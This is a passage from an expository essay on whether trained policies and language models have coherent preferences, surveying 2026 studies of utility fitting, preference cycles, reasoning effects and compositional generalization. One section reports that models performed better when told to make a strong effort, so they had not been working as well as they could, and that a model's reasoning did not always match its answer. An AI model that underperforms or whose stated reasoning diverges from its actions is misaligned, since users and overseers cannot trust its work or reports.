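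More recent results favor learned symmetry. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a network with no built-in rotational symmetry. On seven sets of molecules, it had lower energy errors than three leading equivariant or partly constrained models, and lower force errors on five of the seven. It also matched the best equivariant model at identifying stable materials. PET needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation.

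Differences in network design may partly explain the disagreement. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic unconstrained network because the transformers they tried were unstable, while PET is a carefully refined transformer. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) calls the debate ongoing and notes that the efficiency gains of equivariant networks often disappear in comparisons that account for their additional parameters. However, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also saw faster improvement when they made the symmetry more detailed within a single design, which is harder to attribute to differences between designs.

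PET does have some symmetries built in. Bigi and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 rotated copies of a structure are enough to teach a network rotational symmetry, which is feasible, especially since large datasets already contain similar structures at many angles. Teaching it to ignore the order of 30 neighboring atoms in its input would take 30! copies, or about 3 × 10³², so PET builds that rule in. By the same rough estimate, a policy might learn from examples to ignore the order of four options on a menu, which have 24 arrangements, but not the order of 30 options.

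Data and computation can therefore close the gap in average accuracy when examples can cover the possible changes to the input, but they don't make the network follow the rule exactly. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found that as a structure rotates, PET's predictions typically vary by 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for forces that the network predicts directly. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports a variation of about half the total error for the most accurate dipole models. Averaging several networks reduces the variation, but halving it takes four times as many networks.

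Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 models on a strict scale, where a perfect score is 1 and a deviation of 0.001 lowers the score to 0.37. Models with built-in rotational symmetry mostly scored 1.000, and PET models scored about 0. PET can still have excellent benchmark results because those measure average error. Some other models build in rotations but not reflections. One of them, DPA-4-Pro, scored 0.99 for rotations and 0.04 for reflections. Bigi and colleagues estimate that teaching reflection takes only one extra copy of each structure, so a model can fail to learn even an easy rule if nobody trains it to.

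Predicted forces can also allow a physical version of a money pump, in which moving an atom around a closed loop releases energy on every lap. Calculating every force as the slope of one energy function makes this impossible, for much the same reason that a single score rules out cycles. Networks that predict forces directly have no such guarantee. In one family of models, switching from direct forces to slopes raised the measured agreement between force and energy from 0.21 to 0.82, and rounding errors may account for part of the remaining gap.

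Predicting forces directly is two to three times faster than calculating them from an energy function, so the guarantee slows every answer. Bigi and colleagues found that models with direct forces often performed worse in applications, even when their test errors were equal or lower. They recommend using direct forces mainly in early training, when speed matters most, then fine-tuning the network to calculate forces from its energy function.

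## How coherent the preferences of trained language models are

Developers rarely train language models to have coherent preferences. They train them to predict text, follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, so the models' choices show how much coherence ordinary training produces by itself. The models look very coherent on the most common test, but stricter tests from 2026 found many more inconsistencies, not all of which are cycles.

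### Fitting a utility to forced choices

Researchers usually test whether a model's preferences are coherent by describing two outcomes and asking the model which it prefers, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They do this for many pairs, fit a utility function to some of the answers, and use it to predict the rest. If the predictions are accurate, the model's choices are at least close to those of an agent with a single ranking of outcomes.

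Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models about 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They listed pairs in both orders and combined the answers. Because answers can vary, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Like Bradley–Terry scoring, this assumes one underlying ranking.

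Larger models had firmer preferences, and a single utility function described their choices better. The share of triples that formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. But 500 outcomes make 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. Three of the four sets of outcomes were about saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was about government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and set.

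### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They tested this in three steps:

1. They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing one feature. For an outcome about receiving a generator, the versions might run from a poor generator to an excellent one.
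2. They kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders" out of 146. For each one they kept, GPT-5.5 had put the seven versions in exactly the intended order, and the ladder had passed two other checks.
3. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, with half the questions in each order.

For each ladder and alternative, this gives a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. Ajayi and colleagues give these examples:

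- *Passes:* 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90.
- *Fails:* 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90. The fifth version is better than the fourth but wins less often.

The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell, and the percentage with a statistically clear upward trend, for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Never fell: off | Never fell: on | Clear rise: off | Clear rise: on |
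|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Larger models weren't always more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training may itself make the smaller model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

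When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 99% of the time. The failures therefore don't seem to come from misjudging which version is better.

The score can be too lenient, because a curve that stays at 0 or 1 throughout passes. A model can therefore score well when the alternatives are so much better or worse that the changed feature never matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the flattest average curves. The score can also be too strict, because one changed answer out of 20 is enough to make a curve fail. GLM-4.5's base version, trained only to predict text, scored just 10.1%, but its win rates came from exact probabilities, so even a tiny drop made a curve fail.

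Ajayi and colleagues add that some neighboring versions may seem identical to a model, that real choices involve several features at once, and that GPT-5.4 models make up six of their 16 test configurations. In one check, they asked GPT-5.5 whether each step changed only the intended feature. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed, but they also counted the 115 inconclusive ladders as passing. The results by subject are even less reliable. Religion had one of the lowest scores, but that score came from a single ladder.

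### Why both findings can be true

Held-out pairs are new pairs of familiar outcomes. Suppose a model's other choices give a parrot a utility of 1, a bicycle 3 and a vacation 5. We can then predict that it will choose the vacation over the parrot without knowing what makes vacations attractive. A model that chose by looking up outcomes in a table of 500 arbitrary scores would pass this test perfectly. A ladder tests new outcomes, such as a longer vacation, that have no score in the table. The model has to place them correctly among the old ones from their descriptions alone.

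The ladder test is also stricter, because a curve fails if it falls at any of six steps. If each step had the same independent chance of going wrong, GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% with reasoning would mean that about 91% of steps went right. That is close to the 94.4% of held-out choices that Zhou and Ackerman predicted correctly, though the two figures measure different things.

A failed curve doesn't always contain a cycle. If the win rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when the outcome improves, both versions of the outcome still usually beat the alternative. The curve contains a cycle only if the worse version usually beats the alternative and the better version usually loses to it. The share of failed curves therefore can't be compared directly with the share of cyclic triples, which Mazeika and colleagues found to be under 1% in the largest models.

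### Noise, wording and cycles

Inconsistent answers can have different causes:

- *Noise.* The model answers the same question differently on different occasions. If it is indifferent among three options and we ask about each pair once, its answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Asking more often reveals the indifference.
- *Wording or order.* A model that always picks the first option listed will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the questions list them that way. Asking again gives the same cycle. Reversing the order reveals the cause.
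- *A true cycle.* The cycle remains after many repetitions, whatever the wording and order.

Averaging over both orders of the options makes a model that always picks the first one look indifferent. Averaging is sensible for estimating a ranking, but in a test of coherence it hides a weakness that a trader could exploit by choosing which option to list first.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies. If the noise is the same for every option, and A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. They asked seven open models about every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom a driverless car should sacrifice. In nearly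 every case, the violations of this rule were larger than such noise would produce. They remained significant for every model and task with the wording and order held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' model than Chawla and colleagues suggest, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A and B have utilities of 2 and 1 with almost no variation, while C averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A almost always beats B but beats C only 84% of the time. This violates the rule, even though the average utilities give a single ranking. Only an actual cycle, like the one with the athlete, is evidence against both models.

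Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer a model gives comes from one of several rankings, each transitive by itself. They fitted up to five rankings, and the effective number for the driving dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. On city populations, DeepSeek's main ranking put Denver 41st out of 50, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. They acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could look like extra rankings. Their mixture also doesn't account for the order of the options, so some of the rankings may partly reflect that order.

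Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided sampling noise by reading the probability of each answer directly. They asked five models, with reasoning off, which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty. Six levels of severity and two orders gave 12 sets per model, or 60 in all. They applied three standards:

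| Standard | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly the stated probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The first result is much better than chance, since random answers to 21 pairs would fit a ranking only about 0.24% of the time. Under the mixture standard, the probabilities of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can't add up to more than 2, for the same reason as with the three tickets in the section on pairwise checks. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 fail because they add up to 2.1, even though the more likely answers fit the ranking A, B, C. The standard does allow a probability of 0.6 for all three, where the more likely answers form a cycle.

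The low score for mixtures is compatible with the findings of Chawla and colleagues, who asked only whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking. A mixture can do that and still get some of the exact probabilities wrong.

Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. We calculate from the reported totals that in eight of the 30, no ranking fitted the preferences in either order. These eight are the best candidates for true cycles, but at least four of them had different cycles in the two orders.

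When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a single moral ranking, and these rankings were very similar. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging can therefore create coherence that the model's answers don't have in any one setting.

### Prices and portfolios

Questions about money can test whether a model's amounts are consistent, as well as its rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveler or tenant and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most this person would pay for an item, and how much one offer's price would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300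 for another, and both have the same listed price, the price change should be $100.

They asked each question 15 times, averaged the answers, and tested whether the remaining disagreement was larger than noise. No model's averages fit a single set of dollar values. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. In 2.1–12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored opposite offers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, and people also answer such questions inconsistently, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than people.

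In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation. With order effects corrected, every model scored 1.000 for preferring an investment that was clearly better on both return and risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. Consistency is easier here than in moral dilemmas, because a simple formula for trading return against risk is enough to rank every option.

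The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of the first two unchanged. When Buchanan and Foster added a clearly worse option, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. When they offered two identical investments, most models strongly favored one position in the list. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can decide a choice between two nearly equal ones. The rankings were fairly stable, so the inconsistency was mainly in how strongly the models preferred one option to another.

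The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets. This supports premise 2, that training can find a suitable function, at least when one formula determines all the right choices.

The tests differ in which causes of inconsistency they can separate:

| Test | Noise | Order and wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Included in the fitted utility | Averages over both orders |
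| Ajayi and colleagues | Averages 20 answers, but one can decide the result | Averages over both orders |
| Chawla and colleagues | Compares violations with simulated noise | Repeats the test with both held fixed |
| Wasson and colleagues | Reads probabilities directly | Tests each order separately, with one wording |
| Ford and colleagues | Tests averages of 15 answers | Compares two kinds of question, with one wording for each |
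| Buchanan and Foster | Reads probabilities where possible, otherwise repeats questions | Measures the effect of position, then corrects for it |

The tests by Chawla and colleagues and by Wasson and colleagues are the most informative about true cycles, but they mainly show that inconsistencies exist within a fixed setting. A true cycle would have to be the same in every setting.

### What reasoning adds

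Reasoning before an answer is direct computation, so its effect gives some idea of how much coherence the quick answers lack. With reasoning, the share of ladder curves that never fell rose by 2 to 33 percentage points in five of the six models, but dropped by 9 points in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The large gains were all in the GPT-5.4 family. The share of curves with a clear upward trend fell in all six models, so part of the improvement may come from flatter curves, which more easily count as never falling.

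Running the full set of comparisons on GPT-5.4 cost Ajayi and colleagues about $62 without reasoning and $593 with it. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning cost $18 and scored higher on this measure of coherence than GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models satisfy the four expected-utility axioms from the first section (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Models across several families and sizes satisfied them more often when reasoning was turned on. But some of the questions stated a clear goal, so better arithmetic may explain part of the gain.

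With reasoning on, a small Qwen3 model chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost entirely by average payoff. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Emotional prompts reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly, so a short instruction can replace one fairly coherent set of preferences with another. The reasoning also doesn't always determine the answer. In one published example, a Qwen3 model reasoned that it should be indifferent between $20 and $30, then chose the $30.

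### Stated preferences and behavior

All these tests measure what models say they would choose. Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the fitted utilities predict how well a model performs tasks. They asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a specified outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judging models then compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

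The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7–53.6%, so there was no clear effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | First entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
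| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Equal effort for a more and a less preferred outcome isn't necessarily incoherent. Someone who prefers saving ten people to saving five may still do their best in both cases, since both are much better than saving no one. But a direct instruction improved the models' work, so they had not been performing as well as they could. They also did no better for a preferred outcome than for no outcome, which is harder to reconcile with a real preference.

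The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed. The result for harmful outcomes suggests that they gave the consequences some weight, but Zhou and Ackerman picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the result may reflect a learned reaction to certain topics. A utility that predicts 94% of a model's answers to a questionnaire may therefore predict little about what the model will work toward. If so, a model could pass every test of its stated choices and still not be coherent as an agent, because its actions would not follow from the same ranking.

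## New combinations of familiar choices

Choices that each look reasonable can still add up to a bad result. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then answer both:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | A: gain $240 (84% chose this) | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
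| Second decision | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Both popular answers are easy to defend. B is worth $250 on average, so A gives up $10 for certainty. C and D cost the same on average, and D leaves some hope of losing nothing. But each person gets the total of both decisions:

- *A and D:* a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.
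- *B and C:* a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

Together, B and C offer the same odds as A and D but $10 more in either case, so anyone who prefers more money should choose them. Yet 73% of people chose the dominated combination, A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, everyone chose B and C.

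Only one set of counts for the 150 people rounds to the reported percentages: 110 chose A and D, 20 chose B and D, 16 chose A and C, and 4 chose B and C. If people's answers to the two decisions had been unrelated, about 109 would have chosen A and D. The actual count is close to that, as we would expect if people considered each decision separately.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with real payments in pounds, at a hundredth of the original amounts. 28% of participants chose the dominated combination, but nobody did when choosing between the four combined gambles. In a survey of the US public that used the original amounts hypothetically, the share fell from 66% to 6% when the gambles were combined.

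Showing people the combined outcomes doesn't always help so much. In another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's examples, the dominated combination was a coin flip between losing $1,000 and getting nothing, and the better one was a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining $100. About half of the respondents chose the dominated combination when they made the two decisions separately, and 29% still chose it when the survey showed the combined outcomes. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

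People in these experiments tended to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, but someone who avoids risk in both choices can also end up with a bad combination. Suppose an investor would accept as little as $40 instead of a coin flip between $0 and $100, but is less cautious with larger sums and would need at least $1,048 to give up a coin flip between $1,000 and $1,100. Offered $41 or the first coin flip, the investor takes the $41. Offered $1,047 or the second coin flip, the investor takes the coin flip. The total is $1,041 or $1,141 with equal probability, while the opposite choices would have given $1,047 or $1,147.

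This investor can satisfy all four expected-utility axioms within each decision, so a policy that gives each option a single score can make the same mistake even though its choices never form a cycle. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that an expected-utility maximizer who makes each decision separately is safe from such pairs only with constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that adding the same sum to every outcome never changes how much the agent would give up to avoid a gamble. Constant absolute risk aversion is enough only if the gambles are independent. If they can be correlated, only an agent indifferent to risk is safe. Indifference to risk is also the exception in Camara's hardness result for investors who care about total income.

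### What the policy has to take as input

A policy that takes only the current menu as input must treat the choice between A and B the same way whether or not it also faces C and D. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) uses this as a test and counts someone as deciding separately if changing the second menu never changes their choice from the first. The simplest remedy is to give the policy both menus and let it choose among the four combinations.

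When decisions come one after another, the policy also needs a record of its earlier choices. If it has already chosen A, it can use that record to avoid the dominated combination, A and D, by choosing C. But A and C together are a sure loss of $510, which may rank even lower in the policy's preferences than A and D. The better combination, B and C, is no longer available. To reach it, the policy would have had to account for the second decision when making the first, so a record of past choices may not be enough without some expectation about future decisions.

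The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With two options per decision, there are about a million histories after 20 decisions and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 100, even if the menus are always the same. Sometimes the policy needs only a short summary of the history. If each decision adds either $0 or $1 and the agent cares only about its total, there are only 101 possible totals after 100 decisions. But for gambles that haven't paid out yet, the policy may need the whole probability distribution of the total. If the summary omits something that matters to the goal, the policy has the same problem as the encoder that didn't receive the number of measurements.

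A language model can take its whole history as text, so nobody has to design a summary of it. But there are about 3.5 billion possible histories of 20 decisions with three options each, and a model trained on a million of them would have seen at most 0.03%. It would have to handle nearly all the others by recombining what it learned.

### Keeping to a plan

A record of the past also makes possible what philosophers call resolute choice, a reply to the money-pump argument. The job candidate in the first section paid a fee to keep the full professorship because they expected to choose the assistant post at the last step. A candidate who could plan at the start to refuse every offer, and keep to that plan, would have the same job without paying.

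The usual objection is that the candidate will still prefer the assistant post at the last step, and so has no reason to keep to the plan. This seems less of a problem for a trained policy, which chooses whatever its training has led it to choose. If its input includes the earlier offers, training can make it choose the full professorship when it has refused those offers, and the assistant post otherwise.

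Such a policy avoids the loss, but no single ranking of the three jobs fits its choices. We could restore a ranking by treating "full professorship after refusing two offers" as a separate outcome, but with enough such distinctions, any behavior would count as coherent. The candidate's preferences also can't determine the plan, because the candidate prefers another job to whichever one the plan leads to.

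The defense also fails if the policy's record is incomplete. Suppose three copies of a policy manage the candidate's career, each with a record of only its own trades. A trader can offer each copy a different one of the dean's three swaps. Each copy pays $20 for what looks like a single improvement, so the candidate loses $60 in total.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each choice is sound with probability 0.99 and errors are independent. The probability that 100 linked choices are all sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Reducing this chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per choice.

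Correlation between errors can change the result completely. In every row of this table, each choice has a 1% chance of being wrong, so there is an average of one error per 100 choices:

| Pattern of errors | Chance of at least one error in 100 choices |
|---|---|
| Independent | 63% |
| Blocks of ten choices, each block all right or all wrong | 10% |
| All 100 choices right or all 100 wrong | 1% |
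| Exactly one error in every 100 choices | 100% |

When errors occur together, more sequences are free of errors, but the others contain more of them. A trained policy probably makes many errors of this kind, because it uses the same parameters every time and is likely to repeat a mistake in similar situations.

These figures include only choices that are wrong individually, and in Tversky and Kahneman's example neither A nor D is. A set of 100 choices contains 4,950 pairs, and Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that one dominated pair is enough to make the whole set dominated.

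The error rate per choice can also rise as tasks get longer. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested two small, older models on web tasks assembled from familiar parts, with 100 tasks of each size. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. For the third column, we calculated the success rate on eight-part tasks if each part failed independently and at the same rate as in the three-part tasks.

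| Model | 3 parts | 8 parts, if errors were independent | 8 parts, actual | 8 parts, with the paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85 | 65 | 19 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97 | 92 | 46 | 88 |

GPT-4o mini's results imply an error rate of about 1% per part in the short tasks, as in the example above, but about 9% in the long ones. The models knew the parts, so the difficulty came either from combining them or from the greater length of the pages and instructions. The paper's method, which learns a simple environment at test time, recovered most of the loss for both models. This is evidence that the models could handle the combinations with help, but the help adds work at test time.

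### Recombining known parts

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) credits the definition to a 2018 paper by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. They introduced SCAN, a test in which networks translate simple commands into actions. A network that has learned "walk twice" and "jump" should also carry out "jump twice", but the networks of that time almost always failed when they had seen "jump" only on its own. SCAN is now mainly of historical interest, although *Same Scene, Different Task* notes that robot control policies can still struggle to combine learned skills.

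Combining the parts of a SCAN command is relatively simple, because "jump" means the same thing in every command. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) argues that earlier tests are similarly simple, since the effects of individual actions explain most of the combined result. When models had to infer from examples how actions affect one another, their success rates fell sharply as problems required more of this inference. At one level, each of the seven models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Only 10.8% of the problems at that level required longer sequences than the examples, so length can't explain most of the failures. These problems are closer than SCAN to the paired gambles, where the value of A depends on what else the person chooses.

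A model that does well on questions about single rules may still do poorly on questions that combine them. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model new rules from training data that the model generates itself. One version used worked solutions and the other, called "sheet-only", did not. On direct questions with numbers that weren't in the training data, both versions scored 87.5%, so a developer who tested only those questions would have had no reason to prefer either version. On questions that required composing the rules, the version trained on worked solutions scored 23.6% and the sheet-only version scored 58.3%. Each version was about 8 points better on direct questions about one of the two rules, but the gap on combined questions appeared for both rules and in all three pairs of training runs.

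*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a composition gap in mathematics, where models can solve the steps of a problem but not the whole. Depending on the model, the gap affected 33–48% of the groups of related problems, or 24–37% after grading errors were removed. In a further test, Qwen3-8B received an outline and the correct answer to every intermediate step for 18 groups that another model of similar size had failed. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. A model this small could therefore usually complete the last step at least once, but a long series of choices needs far more reliability than one success in eight attempts.

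*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews research that shows in more detail what fails. Suppose a network has learned who wrote a novel and where that author was born, and must give the birthplace of the novel's author without writing out its reasoning. One study found that networks could do this only for people and things that had appeared in training examples that combined facts. Another found that the first fact didn't need to have appeared in such examples, but the second had to have appeared in them as a second step. So a network may be able to use a fact in one role but not in another. Networks that run the same layers repeatedly do better, and can follow longer chains of facts if they repeat the layers more times when used. In the notation of the first section, the extra repeats raise f, the computation per answer.

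More varied training also helps. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some combinations of features, such as color and shape, and tested them on others. With the total number of images fixed, the generators did better on new combinations when they had trained on more combinations with fewer images of each. If policies learn in the same way, a developer with a fixed number of training examples should spread them over many different sequences of choices rather than a few.

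However, variety can't make up for a missing skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that also required unfamiliar skills. Even with the formal tasks put into everyday language, gains over the original model were modest.

These results weaken premise 3, that what holds for the training choices also holds for later ones. Most of them measure accuracy rather than coherence, so we can't use them to estimate how often new combinations produce a dominated result. But a policy that can't reliably combine familiar parts is unlikely to detect that two familiar choices conflict.

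### Whether people carry the lesson over

Experiments on people have tested more directly whether learned consistency transfers to new choices, using an inconsistency called preference reversal. Suppose someone would rather have a 90% chance of $10 than a 20% chance of $50, but values the first bet at $8 and the second at $12. A trader can sell this person the second bet for $12, swap it for the first bet, and then buy the first bet back for $8. The person ends up with no bet and $4 less.

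Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) review this research in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. In a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, inconsistent participants had to make cycles of trades like this one and lost money. They soon learned to avoid the losses, including in new tasks of the same kind.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether arbitrage in one setting also reduces preference reversals in another where nobody can exploit them. People faced arbitrage in the first setting. In the second, they chose between and valued hypothetical lotteries whose prizes were environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They reversed their preferences less in the second setting too, mainly because they lowered the values they gave to the riskier bets rather than changing which bet they preferred.

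This result is encouraging for the amortization claim, because discipline on one set of choices improved consistency on another. But the new choices had the same structure as the old ones, with a safer and a riskier bet to compare and value. People could have become more consistent just by learning to value unlikely prizes less, without any general understanding of consistency. A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren supports this reading, since people who had faced a money pump also gave lower values to unlikely prizes outside these tasks.

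The kind of experience also seems to matter. Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in markets where nobody exploited their individual inconsistencies. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decrease. Since ordinary market feedback was not enough to remove the reversals, there is reason to penalize conflicts between a trained policy's answers directly instead of relying on general rewards to remove them.

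People may also differ from trained policies in how they learn. Cherry and Shogren found that explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples helped even when nobody lost money, so some of the improvement may come from people reasoning about each new choice. Such reasoning would be direct computation, and a policy that gives quick answers might not benefit in the same way. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people outside the laboratory avoid money pumps mostly through simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. A policy could learn such a rule easily, but the rule wouldn't prevent it from choosing A and D, which loses $10 without any trader making an offer.

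## Rare cases, new cases and opponents who choose the case

Besides new combinations of familiar choices, the cases that a policy's training didn't cover can include ones too rare for training to have much effect on them, ones of an entirely new kind, and ones that an opponent picks because the policy gets them wrong. Premise 3, that what holds for the training choices also holds for later ones, has to be true in all of these cases.

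### What a low average error allows

Developers usually check a trained policy on held-out cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases. If it makes no errors on 10,000 of them, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below about 0.03%. This bound is on the average over all cases, so the errors could still be concentrated in a few kinds of cases.

Suppose a policy has an average error rate of 0.1%, and one kind of case makes up 0.05% of the distribution. The policy could fail on every case of that kind, and those failures would be only half of its errors. In general, if the average error rate is e and a kind of case has share p, the error rate for that kind can be as high as e/p, or 100% if p is smaller than e. The training signal to correct these failures is also weak, because correcting all of them would lower the average error rate by only 0.05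 percentage points.

If that kind of case later grows to 5% of the total, the error rate rises to at least 5%, fifty times what the developer measured, even though the policy hasn't changed. The test puts no limit on the error rate for cases absent from the training distribution, such as the distant observations on which the posterior estimators' variance collapsed.

Even one error can make a policy incoherent. The policy described in the section on pairwise checks was wrong about only 0.0002% of pairs, but a trader could still have exploited it because it preferred the worst of its 1,000 options to the best.

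### How often new kinds of case arrive

A developer can estimate how often a policy will meet a new kind of case from the cases it has already met. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind as the share of past cases whose kind occurred exactly once. If a policy has made 1,000,000 decisions and 120,000 of them were on kinds of case that occurred only once, the estimate is 12%. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this estimation problem to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

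This works because the next decision is in almost the same position as a past decision that has been set aside from the other 999,999. If we set aside each past decision in turn, its kind is missing from the rest only if it is one of the 120,000 one-offs. So 12% of the decisions would have been new to someone who had seen only the others.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate, due to McAllester and Ortiz. With N independent cases, the estimate is within

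1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true chance, with probability at least 1 − γ. For a million decisions and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this is about 0.5 percentage points, so the true chance is probably between 11.5% and 12.5%. For 10,000 decisions the margin is about 5 points.

If each later decision has a 12% chance of being of an unseen kind, the chance that ten decisions include at least one is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. A policy that has to keep its choices coherent over a long series will therefore nearly always face at least one new kind of decision.

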